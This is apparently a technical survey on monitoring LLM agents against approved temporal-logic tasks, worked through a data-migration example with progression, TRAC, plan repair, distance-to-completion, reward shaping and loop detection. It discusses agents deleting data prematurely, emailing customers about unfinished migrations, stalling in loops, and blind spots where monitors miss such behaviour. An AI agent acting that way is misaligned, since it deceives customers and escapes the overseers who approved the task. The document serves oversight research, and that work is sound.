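After the backup, the milestones still to come are $\mathbf{F}(m \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n))$. When the migration succeeds, *m* becomes true. No *v* has occurred at this step, so the inner part stays as it was:

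$$
\big(\mathbf{F}(m \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n))\big)^+ \;=\; \big(\text{true} \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)\big) \;\vee\; \mathbf{F}(m \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n))
$$

The part before the "or" counts this migration and leaves verification and notification to do. The part after it ignores this migration and waits for another. Any run that satisfies the longer requirement also satisfies the shorter one, so the whole formula simplifies to

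$$\mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)$$

A *v* then reduces $\mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)$ to $\mathbf{F}\,n$, and an *n* reduces $\mathbf{F}\,n$ to true. If the agent emails the customers before verification, the formula stays at $\mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)$, just as the automaton stays in $q_2$.

The monitor of Winkler and colleagues reaches a verdict by progressing the formula twice at each step, first as if the run ended there and then as if it continued. If the first result is true, the trace so far satisfies the task, and the monitor checks whether any continuation could violate the second. If the first result is false, the monitor checks whether any continuation could satisfy the second. After the migration, the task would fail if the run ended there, but $\mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)$ can still be satisfied, so the verdict is "currently violated".

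The satisfiability check can also detect conflicts between rules. In the earlier example, the deletion is required and must come before the customer emails. If the agent sends the emails first, the remaining formula includes $\mathbf{F}\,d \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg d$, which means "delete eventually, and never delete". No run can satisfy that, so the monitor reports a permanent violation before the agent has broken either rule.

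If the formula isn't simplified, it can double in length at every step. Suitable simplification limits the process to finitely many formulas, each corresponding to a state of an automaton. The formulas eventually repeat, so the monitor can store the result of each check and reuse it.

### Progression compared with a prebuilt automaton

An automaton requires almost all its computation before the run, whereas progression spreads computation over the run and computes only the formulas that the actual trace produces. Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on 8,108 formula-trace pairs, allowing three minutes per pair. Some formulas came from a synthesis competition. For the others, software extracted rules from the logs of real business processes and joined them into large formulas. The table gives the results for the business-process formulas, with median times for the pairs each method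 completed.

| Method | Pairs completed, of 3,637 | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton, built with the Spot library | 2,621 (72%) | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 (97%) | 0.19 s |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 (98%) | 0.11 s |

Across both sets, progression handled 18% more pairs than the automaton, and the combined method handled about 30% more. When progression and the automaton both succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast. Nearly all of its failures occurred while the software was still building it.

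The combined method starts monitoring by progression immediately, builds the automaton in the background, and switches to it when it is ready. On average, it was about 20% faster than progression alone. It switched to the automaton on 51% of the business-process pairs and 60% of the competition pairs, and used only progression on the rest.

Progression can be slow to reach permanent verdicts, including "permanently violated", the verdict an overseer most needs to get quickly. Whenever progression ran out of time on a pair that the automaton completed, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues think this is probably because proving that no continuation exists is harder for their solver than finding one.

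Progression had a clearer advantage on tasks that compare numbers. It handled 32 of 36 examples, while the automaton method handled 19 and often did not finish its preparation. No method can handle every such task, because the general problem is undecidable.

The migration task needs only a six-state table, so there is little reason to avoid the automaton. Progression is more useful when an approval includes a company's whole rulebook, or when the overseer adds rules during the run. Alamdari and colleagues note that a monitor using progression can add or drop a rule without rebuilding anything. The overseer must still say whether a new rule covers the steps already taken. If the rule does, the monitor can progress it through the stored trace.

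Progressing each rule separately also identifies the broken rule, as running one automaton per rule does.

### A status for every part of the formula

The automaton's state and the remaining formula both omit some details of what the agent did. Suppose the migration tool fails, the agent emails the customers anyway, and a second attempt at the migration then succeeds. The automaton is in $q_2$, just as it would be if the agent had sent no email.

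*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps more of this history. It splits the formula into a tree, with single events at the bottom and the whole formula at the top. For every part of the tree and every step so far, it records whether that part, evaluated from that step onward, is true, false or still open. It marks a part true or false only when no later steps can change the result.

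Here are five of the eight parts of $\mathbf{F}(m \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n))$ once the second attempt has succeeded:

| Part | From step 1 (tool fails) | From step 2 (early email) | From step 3 (migration succeeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | false | true | false |
| $\mathbf{F}\,n$ | true | true | open |
| $m$ | false | false | true |
| $m \wedge \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \mathbf{F}\,n)$ | false | false | open |
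| the whole formula | open | open | open |

The top two rows show a reviewer that the agent has already sent a notification, and the bottom row shows that it did not complete the task. If the agent had sent no early email, $n$ would be false and $\mathbf{F}\,n$ open throughout. The raw trace also contains the email, but the table connects it to the requirement it did not satisfy.

Brindise and colleagues compress each row into a "signature" by merging repeated values, so that false, false, true becomes false, true. In their example, an agent must collect two keys, and the signatures show which key it has picked up so far. Signatures are useful for comparing how different repairs went about a task, but they don't help find a stall, because merging removes the timing that the full table keeps. An agent that has copied its backup five times has the same signature as one that has copied it 500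 times.

The extra detail requires more computation. The bound grows with the square of the trace's length, whereas an automaton needs one lookup per step. "Open" can also mean that the algorithm has missed a conclusion. For example, it leaves "$p$ and not $p$" open when the status of $p$ is open, although the formula can't be true.

The paper presents the theory and a prototype, both intended for exploration in reinforcement learning. It doesn't test whether the record helps human reviewers. People read temporal formulas badly, so the record would probably be more useful to an engineer investigating a failed run than to an overseer watching a live one.

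### TRAC

TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a system by Alamdari and colleagues, uses language models to label events and then ordinary code to progress the formulas. For each verdict, it saves the steps at which the formula changed, with the agent's inputs and outputs, so that a person can trace the cause.

TRAC has only three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and neither yet. It uses the version of temporal logic for infinite runs, so it never treats the end of a job as a deadline. The rule that every deletion is eventually logged always gets "neither yet", and only the remaining formula shows whether an entry is missing.

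It also reports a violation only when the formula reduces to "false". It doesn't separately check whether the formula can still be satisfied, so it can miss an impossible combination such as $\mathbf{F}\,d \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg d$. The conflict between the deletion and email rules could plausibly appear in an ordinary approval, although Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases are rare in real specifications.

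The experiments on detecting violations used three simulated environments. In Trucks, an agent delivers packages under rules such as "deliver package 2 before package 1". In TextWorld, it cooks a meal and must, for instance, examine each item right after picking it up. In ScienceWorld, it carries out simple science experiments, and if it opens a door, it must go through it at the next step.

Six language models served as labellers. They were 98% to 99% accurate in ScienceWorld and 87% to 99% in TextWorld, but only 77% to 79% in Trucks. The largest models did no better in Trucks than a model with seven billion parameters, so the prompt or the events may have made labelling harder.

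Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language-model judges that read the whole log and the rules in plain English. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. TRAC scored highest, and even with a small model as labeller it matched or beat the largest judges. Giving the judges the correct events for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble reasoning about order and time rather than recognising events.

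The correct answers for this comparison came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. TRAC's logic is exact, so using its answers is reasonable for the first violation of a rule. After that violation, the version of TRAC in this test resets the formula to its original form, so a judge that treats repeated violations differently could lose points.

A separate experiment removed the labelling problem and tested longer gaps between events. Each step of an artificial log described a random animal, shape, colour and number, and the models had to judge whether one event eventually followed another, the same pattern as "migrate, then verify". The gap between the two events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

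Smaller models began to make more mistakes at a gap of about 10 steps, and their accuracy eventually fell almost to chance. The strongest models coped with this rule, but when it had 16 alternative sequences, their accuracy declined as the gap grew. Accuracy also fell when models had to judge more rules at once or when each step described more objects.

The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools, so current ones would presumably handle longer gaps. The automaton can handle a gap of any length. If the agent makes its backup at step 3 and completes the migration at step 900, the monitor stays in $q_1$ between those steps.

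**Preventing violations.** In another version, TRAC also tries to predict violations. It samples what the agent might do over the next three steps and estimates the risk that the agent will break a rule. If the risk is too high, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five possible outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the remaining formula to the agent's prompt, in plain English, and asks the agent to check its compliance.
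- It replaces the agent's output with one from a copy of the model that has instructions only to obey the rules, not to do the task.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The agents already had the rules at every step, so the improvement didn't come from telling them something new. No intervention was best in every case, so a developer would have to find out which one works for their agent.

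Adding the remaining formula to the prompt could help after a plan repair, because the formula would still include a migration that the repair had dropped. Soteria's reminder lists the steps left in the plan, so it would omit that migration.

Nobody has shown that this works for repairs, because TRAC's experiments tested behavioural constraints, not whether a repaired plan was making progress. TRAC's predictor estimates the risk of future violations. An agent that copies its backup forever doesn't commit any, so its estimated risk would stay at zero.

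### Showing the automaton to an operator

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows task automata to human operators while the robots work. The operators supervise a group of robots that fight fires, rescue casualties and repair leaks in a chemical plant. In the main simulation, 40 robots handled 41 tasks in 11 minutes. Operators could use each task's automaton to follow its progress and check that the robots kept to the required order, such as rescuing people before dealing with fires. The system also turns the automaton into a simpler graph of which tasks must come before others, which may be easier to read under pressure.

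In a study with 18 volunteers, non-experts needed 48 seconds to plan with the system, compared with 101 seconds by hand, and participants reported a lower workload. These results are for the whole system, which also generated plans and assigned robots to them. Chen and colleagues did not test the automaton display separately, so the study can't show whether seeing it helped.

Their monitor also calculates the distance from the current state to an accepting one, which is the length of the shortest path, or infinity if there is no path. For the migration task, the distance would be 4 in $q_0$, 3 in $q_1$ and 0 in $q_4$. An overseer would find it easier to follow than a verdict that stays the same until the end. But the distance counts arrows in the automaton, not the work each one takes, so it is 3 in $q_1$ whether the new server is running or has been switched off.

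## Testing a repaired plan before it runs

The task automaton doesn't describe servers or disks, so a monitor also needs a world model to judge a repaired plan before it runs. The world model describes which actions are possible and what effects they have. The monitor can use it to predict the plan's effects and compare them with the approved task.

### Three ways to repair a plan

The smallest repairs patch the old plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes five small programs that do this without calling a language model. The first tries other orders for an action's arguments, which would fix a migration command with the source and target servers swapped. The second reorders actions, and the third removes actions that are redundant or undo each other. The fourth cuts everything after the point where the plan first reaches the goal. The fifth calls a conventional planner to fill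 a gap between two valid parts of the plan.

These programs depend on how the goal is written, and in planning a goal usually describes only the final state. If the goal is "the records are on the new server and the customers have been notified", the backup and the verification contribute nothing to it, so the third program could remove both. The shorter plan would be valid, but it would leave the task automaton in $q_0$.

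Replanning discards the remaining steps and makes a new plan from the current state. Some systems combine it with patching. In *GAVEL* (2026), a language model proposes a plan, and a program predicts its effects on a graph of the robot's surroundings. If an object would be too far away for the robot to grasp, the program inserts a step to go to it. If the object is in a closed container, the program inserts steps to go to the container and open it. When no such edit is available, the list of errors goes back to the language model. An edit can make a plan worse, so the program keeps the best version so far. It stops if an edit produces a plan it has already considered.

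The third kind of repair works on a hierarchy of tasks. A planner breaks a task such as "migrate the customer data" into subtasks, then breaks those into actions. Written methods define the permitted ways to break up each task. When an action fails, the planner tries to find another method for the subtask that contains it, and moves up the hierarchy only if it finds none.

### What counts as a repair

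*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) shows that three hierarchical repair algorithms define the problem differently. Suppose the planner has broken a task into actions *a*, *b* and *c*. After *a* and *b* have run, *c* becomes impossible, but another method would do the task through *a′*, *b′* and *c′*. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER start the task again, so the whole run is *a, b, a′, b′, c′*. Rewrite requires the whole run, including the actions already taken, to be one that the methods could have produced from the start. No method produces *a, b, a′, b′, c′*, so Rewrite rejects it.

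IPyHOPPER requires only that each remaining action be possible when its turn comes. SHOPFixer also checks the conditions attached to the methods above the actions. Every SHOPFixer repair is therefore a possible IPyHOPPER repair, but some IPyHOPPER repairs fail SHOPFixer's test. Rewrite can find some repairs that neither SHOPFixer nor IPyHOPPER can.

In one test, a satellite calibrated its instrument and pointed it at a target, but the instrument then lost its calibration. The methods required an observation after every calibration, so no legitimate plan could contain two calibrations in a row. Rewrite classified the problem as unsolvable, while SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER added a second calibration. On the satellite problems, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every plan, and Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%. In a set about planetary rovers, Rewrite failed on 99 runs and SHOPFixer on 35. Rewrite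 solved every problem in a third set, about filling manufacturing orders, where the methods restricted the choice of actions less.

An overseer who tells an agent that it "may repair the plan" therefore hasn't fully specified which repairs are allowed. If the company's procedure includes exactly one backup per migration, a repair that makes a second backup is legitimate under two of these definitions but not the third. The task automaton permits the second backup. Like Rewrite, it checks the whole run, since $q_1$ summarises everything that has happened so far, but a second *b* leaves it in $q_1$.

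### Similarity to the old plan

Planning researchers often judge a repair by its "stability", or how closely the new plan resembles the old one. Zaidins and colleagues cite a 2006 result that repairing a plan can be faster than replanning from scratch and can change less of the plan. Stability is useful when other people have arranged their work around the old plan, but it is a poor measure of progress.

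A repair that only drops the migration keeps three of the agent's four original steps but leaves the task unfinished. Another repair might copy the records with a different tool, compare checksums and notify customers through their account pages. This repair keeps almost none of the original steps but can still reach $q_4$.

Aghzal and colleagues found a similar gap in their web agents. After one round of replanning, the share of perfect matches with human-written subgoals fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals and more of their tasks. The size of the gain in completed subgoals is uncertain because the checker that measured it was wrong in roughly one case in five. The new plans looked less like the human ones probably because the agents had explored the websites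 by then and knew which steps would work.

### Distance to completion

The test of a repair combines the world model with the automaton. Let $s$ be the state of the world, for example which servers are running and where the records are, and let $q$ be the automaton's state. An action $a$ changes the world from $s$ to $s'$. The labelling function $L$ determines which event that change counts as, and the transition table gives the automaton's next state:

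$$(s, q) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} \big(s',\; \delta(q, L(s,a,s'))\big)$$

The monitor starts from the current pair and applies the repaired plan one action at a time. The repair passes if every action is possible when it is applied and the last pair contains an accepting state.

The distance to completion, $D(s,q)$, is the lowest total cost of any sequence of actions from $(s,q)$ to a pair with an accepting state. If no such sequence exists, the distance is infinite. A program can calculate it with an ordinary shortest-path search.

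Suppose every action costs 1 and the only complication is that the new server's disk may be full. If it is, someone has to add another disk before the migration can work.

| Automaton state | Distance, disk has room | Distance, disk full |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (nothing done) | 4 | 5 |
| $q_1$ (backed up) | 3 | 4 |
| $q_2$ (migrated) | 2 | 2 |
| $q_3$ (verified) | 1 | 1 |
| $q_4$ (customers notified) | 0 | 0 |
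| X (dead) | ∞ | ∞ |

A full disk no longer matters once the records have moved. If the new server is permanently unavailable and nothing can replace it, the distance from $q_1$ is infinite, even though the automaton alone still has a path to $q_4$.

The idea comes from robotics. In *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems*, Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012) call this distance an energy function, by analogy with the functions engineers use to prove that a machine settles into a stable position. Their robots patrol for ever and must reach accepting states again and again, so the energy is the distance to the accepting states from which a robot can keep doing so. The migration ends, so its distance can be measured to any accepting state.

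Ding and colleagues list three properties of the energy function. First, a run that satisfies the task never passes through a state with infinite energy, so a monitor can reject a repair at the first such state. Second, the accepting states on a successful run have zero energy. An accepting state has infinite energy if the robot can't keep returning to accepting states from it, but this doesn't happen in tasks that end. Third, from every state with positive, finite energy, at least one available step lowers the energy, so a useful next action exists even if the agent hasn't found it.

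### Four repairs after the disk fills

The agent has made its backup and is in $q_1$ with a distance of 3. The migration tool stops because the disk on the new server is full, and the distance rises to 4. The company has a spare disk. The agent could also delete the old database and give its disk to the new server. Here are four repairs it might propose:

| Repair | Predicted automaton states | Distance at the end | Result |
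|---|---|---|---|
| Add the spare disk, migrate, verify, notify | $q_1, q_2, q_3, q_4$ | 0 | accepted |
| Delete the old database for its space, migrate from the backup, verify, notify | X, X, X, X | ∞ | rejected |
| Tidy the logs, repeat the backup | $q_1, q_1$ | 4 | does not finish the task |
| Run the same command again, verify, notify | $q_1, q_1, q_1$ | 4 | rejected, if the model includes the full disk |

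The first two repairs have the same length, and both end with verified records on the new server and an email to every customer. A planner that checks only the final state would have little basis for choosing between them. Only the automaton rules out the second, because the deletion comes before verification.

The third repair does no harm. Both actions succeed, but tidying the old server's logs frees no space on the new one, and the second backup leaves the automaton in the same state. The agent could still add the disk afterward, so a monitor should request the rest of the plan instead of treating the repair as a violation.

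Whether the fourth repair passes depends entirely on the world model. If the model includes the full disk, it predicts that the command will fail again, the comparison script will have nothing to compare, and the customers will get an email about a migration that hasn't happened. If the model leaves out disk space, it predicts a successful migration, and the repair passes. Its cost would be 3, so a planner that minimizes cost would choose it over the first. The monitor should add the cause of a failure to the model before testing any repair, or the agent may end up in a retry loop.

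A world model can also be wrong in the opposite direction, so that a feasible task looks impossible. People usually write these models for jobs that go well, so they may leave out the actions needed to recover from a failure. When Zaidins and colleagues added failures to standard planning problems, they had to give one set a new "reset" action, because otherwise many of the failures would have had no remedy. If the model has no "add a disk" action, the distance from $q_1$ becomes infinite and the monitor reports that the task is impossible, although someone could solve the problem in ten minutes.

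Few systems for language-model agents do all of this. In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues found no enforcement system that responds to a violation with new steps that obey every safety rule and still lead toward the goal. The closest, Agent-C, replaces only a single call. Dantas and colleagues see translation as a main obstacle, because repair algorithms need formal plans and language models write theirs in ordinary English. *GAVEL*, published a month later, does check both the goal and the safety rules before it runs a plan, but it does so for a robot whose surroundings can be represented as a graph. An agent that uses a dozen well-documented tools may be an easier case than a robot, because someone can write down what each tool needs and does.

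### Letting the plan change while the distance falls

An agent may replan many times, and often it plans only a few steps ahead. None of these short plans reaches $q_4$, so the monitor can't require each plan to reach it. The monitor also can't require every action to reduce the distance to $q_4$, because that would forbid harmless detours.

Ding and colleagues solve this with a condition on where each plan ends. Their robot plans $N$ steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans $N$ steps again from its new position. Let $p_{N|k}$ be the last state of the plan made at time $k$, and $V$ the energy. As long as the previous plan did not reach zero energy, the new plan must satisfy

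$$V(p_{N|k}) < V(p_{N|k-1})$$

In words, each new plan has to end closer to completion than the last one did. The route is otherwise free.

Suppose the migration agent plans three steps ahead and wants to tidy the logs and check the mailing list along the way:

| Plan | Distance now | Three planned steps | Distance at the end of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Tidy logs, check mailing list, add the spare disk | 3 |
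| 2 | 4 | Check mailing list, attach network storage, migrate | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | Add the spare disk, migrate, verify | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | Migrate, verify, notify | 0 |

The agent revises its plan for where to find the space twice. Its actual distance stays at 4 for the first two steps, but the distance at the end of the plan falls with each revision. If the agent proposed a third detour in plan 3, that plan would end at a distance of 2 at best, and the monitor would reject it.

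A suitable plan always exists, because the agent can keep the rest of its previous plan and add one step that reduces the distance. The third property guarantees that such a step exists. A finite system has only finitely many possible distances, so the distance at the end of the plan can't keep falling forever, and some plan eventually reaches zero. After that, each new plan must reach zero at the moment the previous plan would have, so the agent can't keep postponing the finish.

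In one test, a simulated robot on a grid of 100 positions had to visit a base, a survey site and a recharging station in order while avoiding unsafe places. It also collected rewards that appeared and faded unpredictably, so it had to replan at every step. The automaton had 12 states, which made 1,200 pairs of position and state, and preparing the energy function took four seconds on a laptop. The robot first reached an accepting state after 55 steps.

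The proof assumes a finite system in which each action has one known result and some action is always available. The experiment changed the rewards but not the map, whereas a disk that fills up changes the map. If that raises the distance from 3 to 4, the agent is not at fault, but its next plan may be unable to end closer than its last one, so the monitor has to restart the comparison. The argument holds from the last such disruption onward, but if a new one arrives every hour, the agent can satisfy the rule between disruptions and still never finish. Actions with uncertain results cause a similar problem, because a plan that should end at 0 may end at 3 if the migration fails. Ding and colleagues leave such systems to later work.

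### Reward shaping

Reward machines offer another measure of progress. In reward shaping, a trainer adds small rewards during a task so that the agent doesn't have to wait until the end to learn whether it is doing well. The standard method gives each state $u$ of the machine a number $\Phi(u)$, called its potential, and adds this reward to every step from $u$ to $u'$:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

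*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets each state's potential to its value, the discounted reward an agent would collect by taking the shortest path through the machine from that state. For the migration task, with a reward of 1 for reaching $q_4$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the potentials of $q_0$ to $q_3$ are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. States where the run ends, here $q_4$ and X, have a potential of 0.

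The sign should be checked before anyone uses this on a monitor, because the original journal article on reward machines defines the potential as the negative of the value. The table shows both versions, and its last row includes the task's own reward of 1. The undo step assumes an automaton with the event *r*.

| Step | Positive potentials | Negative potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Migrate ($q_1$ to $q_2$) | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
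| Wait in $q_1$ | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 | +0.081 |
| Undo the migration ($q_2$ to $q_1$) | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | +0.171 |
| Delete too early ($q_1$ to X) | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | +0.81 |
| Notify ($q_3$ to $q_4$) | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 2 |

When the potentials are positive, a step that advances the task gets no penalty, and a waiting step gets a penalty of a tenth of the state's potential. When they are negative, waiting and even the forbidden deletion get a reward. The original article describes the same effect in its coffee example, where the robot gets 0.9 or 1 for stepping on a decoration.

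Potentials of either sign are safe for training. When the rewards are discounted and summed over a complete run from $q_1$, the potentials cancel except for $-\Phi(q_1)$, which is the same whatever the agent does and so can't change which behaviour is best. But a monitor needs positive potentials because it reads the figures partway through a run. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) also uses positive potentials, based on $\gamma$ raised to the power of the distance to the goal. With these, the best behaviour has a total of zero, and every inferior move lowers the total.

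The same cancellation means that an agent gains nothing by leaving a state and returning to it. If it migrates the records and then undoes the migration, returning to $q_1$, its discounted total is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.171), or about −0.154, the same as if it had waited for two steps.

A fixed bonus for each advance doesn't have this property. With a bonus of 1 per advance, an agent in $q_1$ that finishes the job collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in bonuses and 0.81 for the task itself, for a total of 3.52. An agent that migrates and undoes the migration forever collects a bonus every second step, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) restates the general result that, for any shaping reward that isn't a difference of potentials, there is some task in which the agent's best behaviour with the added rewards isn't the best without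 them.

Potentials also work when the state is uncertain. Parac and colleagues average them over the possible states. If the automaton is in $q_2$ and a detector reports a verification that has a 62% chance of being real, the step scores about −0.03, compared with −0.09 for waiting in $q_2$ and 0 for a verification that is certain to be real.

On their own, these potentials, like the automaton, don't reflect the state of the world, so an agent that adds a disk and an agent that tidies the logs both stay in $q_1$ and both score −0.081. The two scores differ if the potential depends on the distance to completion, $D$, for example as $\gamma^{D-1}$ for unfinished tasks. With the disk full, the potential in $q_1$ is then 0.729. Adding a disk raises it to 0.81 and scores 0, while tidying the logs scores −0.073. This form of shaping adds little to the distance itself except a convenient running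 total, and "four actions left" is easier for an overseer to understand.

### When no repair can complete the task

Now suppose the company has no spare disk and can't get one. The only space is on the disk that holds the old database. No plan can reach $q_4$ without deleting that database before verification, so the distance is infinite.

The first option is to keep the approved task and change what the agent can do. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, 2022) does this for robots. The program suggests a change to one of the robot's skills that would make the task possible, then tests whether the robot can physically perform the changed skill. If it can't, that result becomes a constraint on the next suggestion. The user can limit which parts of a skill may change. For the migration agent, the equivalent would be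 a tool that compresses the records, or permission to rent storage, which the overseer may have to grant.

If nothing of the kind is available, part of the task has to give way. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose which part.

**Relaxed satisfaction.** *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2020) divides the task into hard and soft constraints. Its automaton lets the robot take a transition without the required event, but adds a penalty. The penalty is infinite for breaking a hard constraint, and for a soft one it grows with the number of events that are missing or out of place. The method adds these penalties to the energy function used by Ding and colleagues, and updates the function when the robot's sensor readings contradict its map. Any plan with a finite total penalty is certain to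 respect the hard constraints.

If the ban on deletion is a hard constraint and the milestones are soft, the migration agent would minimize its penalty by skipping the migration and the verification, which count as two missing events. It would still email every customer about a migration that never took place, because leaving out the emails would count as a third missing event.

Rahmani and O'Kane (2020), in *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, let the user rank the soft constraints instead. With $n$ constraints, breaking number $i$ adds a penalty of $n^{n-i}$, so for three constraints the penalties are 9, 3 and 1. Breaking the second and third together adds a smaller penalty than breaking the first, and the planner never breaks a more important constraint to satisfy less important ones. A ranking would not by itself prevent the misleading emails, since each constraint is scored separately.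 The overseer would have to make "no email without a verified migration" a hard constraint.

*On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) studies how to replace an impossible task with the closest possible one. The program may remove conditions from the automaton's arrows, and the closest revision removes the fewest. Finding it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, but the paper's approximate method usually found the best answer in experiments.

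One of their examples shows that logically consistent rules can still be impossible for a robot to satisfy together. One rule requires object 2 to be in a certain place once object 1 is there. Another forbids object 1 from being there until object 2 is. Both rules hold if the objects arrive at the same moment, but the robot can move only one object at a time.

The automaton for the migration can be written without the dead state, so that the arrow from $q_1$ back to itself carries the condition "no deletion". Removing that one condition makes the task possible, because the agent can then delete the old database, load the records from the backup, verify them and notify the customers. Giving up the migration would mean removing two conditions, *m* and *v*. Counting conditions treats them all as equally important, which they seldom are, so the minimal revision lifts the only prohibition the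 overseer imposed.

**Resetting a broken rule.** *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for business processes, where the steps already taken are a matter of record. The planner keeps that record fixed and finds the way to finish within the rules that has the lowest total penalty. Each rule has its own automaton. If the planner can't obey every rule, it may reset an automaton to its initial state, which adds to the penalty. In the main example, the treatment of a broken hip, doctors must not order an X-ray after the decision to operate. If they have already broken that rule, the planner accepts the penalty for one reset and continues.

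In tests with up to seven rules, preparing the problem took between 2 and 34 seconds and the search took about a second at most, which is fast enough for most office work. The planner assumes that every action has one known result. Because waiting also counts against a plan, the planner may avoid the situation in which a rule applies. For example, if every migration needs a verification the next day, the best-scoring plan could be to leave the records where they are.

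Every automaton must end in an accepting state. In the migration, the automaton for the ban on deletion accepts in its initial state, so a reset after an early deletion returns it to an accepting state. The automaton for the milestones doesn't accept in its initial state, so no number of resets can make up for a missing migration. With no spare disk, the planner would delete the old database, incur the penalty for one reset and finish the other steps.

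| Method | What the agent would do about the full disk |
|---|---|
| Relaxed satisfaction, ban on deletion hard | Keep the old database, skip migration and verification, email the customers |
| Minimal revision | Lift the ban, delete the old database, then migrate |
| Resetting a broken rule | Delete the old database, record one violation, then migrate |

### Whether to ask the overseer again

Each method's answer is optimal by its own measure, but most overseers would want to hear about it before the agent acted on it. This is the main argument for re-approval, which means returning to the overseer because the task itself would have to change. A programmer chose the measure of closeness, and the overseer may never have seen it. The finding that the task is impossible comes from a world model, which may lack the action that would help. An overseer who knows about a spare disk in another building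 can easily correct that omission.

There are reasonable arguments against stopping to ask the overseer. The overseer may be asleep while the agent holds up a system that other people need. People who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading. Some changes are trivial, such as sending emails at nine instead of eight. An agent that stops at the first impossible condition may deliver nothing when most of the job was still feasible.

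*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) assigns a value to giving up, just as it does to the other options. When making a new plan is worth less than giving up, repair is the best choice only while the disruption stays below a threshold. The calculation is sensible, but it requires a figure for what an abandoned job is worth, and for an approved task the overseer has to supply that figure.

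The overseer can settle much of the disagreement in advance. A ranking of soft constraints approved along with the task is part of the task, so the agent can follow it without asking again. The agent can also reset minor rules at an agreed penalty, as long as the overseer gets a list of the resets afterward. A minimal revision should always go back to the overseer, because it produces an automaton that nobody has approved. Kim and colleagues intend it as feedback, so that the user can see why the task failed and choose among feasible alternatives. Any reset that would excuse a prohibited action should also go back to the overseer.

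The request should include the milestone the agent can't reach, the fact in the world model that blocks it, and two or three alternatives written as ordinary sequences of steps. "Delete the old database before checking the new one" will get a more careful answer than "remove one condition from $q_1$". Until it gets an answer, the agent should keep the backup, leave the old database alone and send no emails.

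## Detecting a stalled or sidetracked repair during execution

A repair can pass its test and still fail when the agent carries it out. The world model may omit a permission that the new disk needs, or the agent may drop the plan after its first step. The monitor must then detect from the run that the task has stopped advancing.

When the agent in $q_1$ finds that its new server has run out of disk space, its repair could stall or get sidetracked. In a stalled repair, the agent keeps trying and failing to bring about the next required event, for example by repeatedly running the migration tool with different options. It needs a different method. In a sidetracked repair, the agent's actions succeed but don't bring about that event. It might tidy the logs, copy the backup again and write a guide to the new database, in which case it mostly needs a reminder of the task.

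### Four signals

The simplest signal is how long the automaton has stayed in one state. The monitor should track both the number of steps and the elapsed time, because one copying command can take six hours and forty small queries can take a minute. A long stay suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show whether the agent is stalled or sidetracked.

A second signal is that the distance to completion hasn't fallen within a set budget. Unlike the automaton's state, the distance changes when the agent adds the disk. But it depends on the world model, so it can miss progress that the model doesn't describe.

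Repeating the same actions usually indicates a stall. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a 2026 paper, describes an agent that fingerprints each tool call by the tool's name and arguments, then compares the fingerprint with the last 20. This catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added the check after seeing agents repeatedly read the same non-existent file. Their existing step limits caught these loops much later.

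Such loops used to be common. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found identical calls on at least three consecutive turns in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. Only 3.6% of the first model's runs had consecutive reasoning steps with more than 75% overlap in their text.

Exact matching misses loops with small variations. In *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (2026), Kadu and Krishnan describe an agent that has to put a clean mug on a table. It wrongly decides the mug is in a cabinet, opens cabinets 1, 2 and 3, then tries cabinet 1 again, and continues this way until it runs out of steps. Most of these calls have different arguments, but none brings the agent closer to finding the mug.

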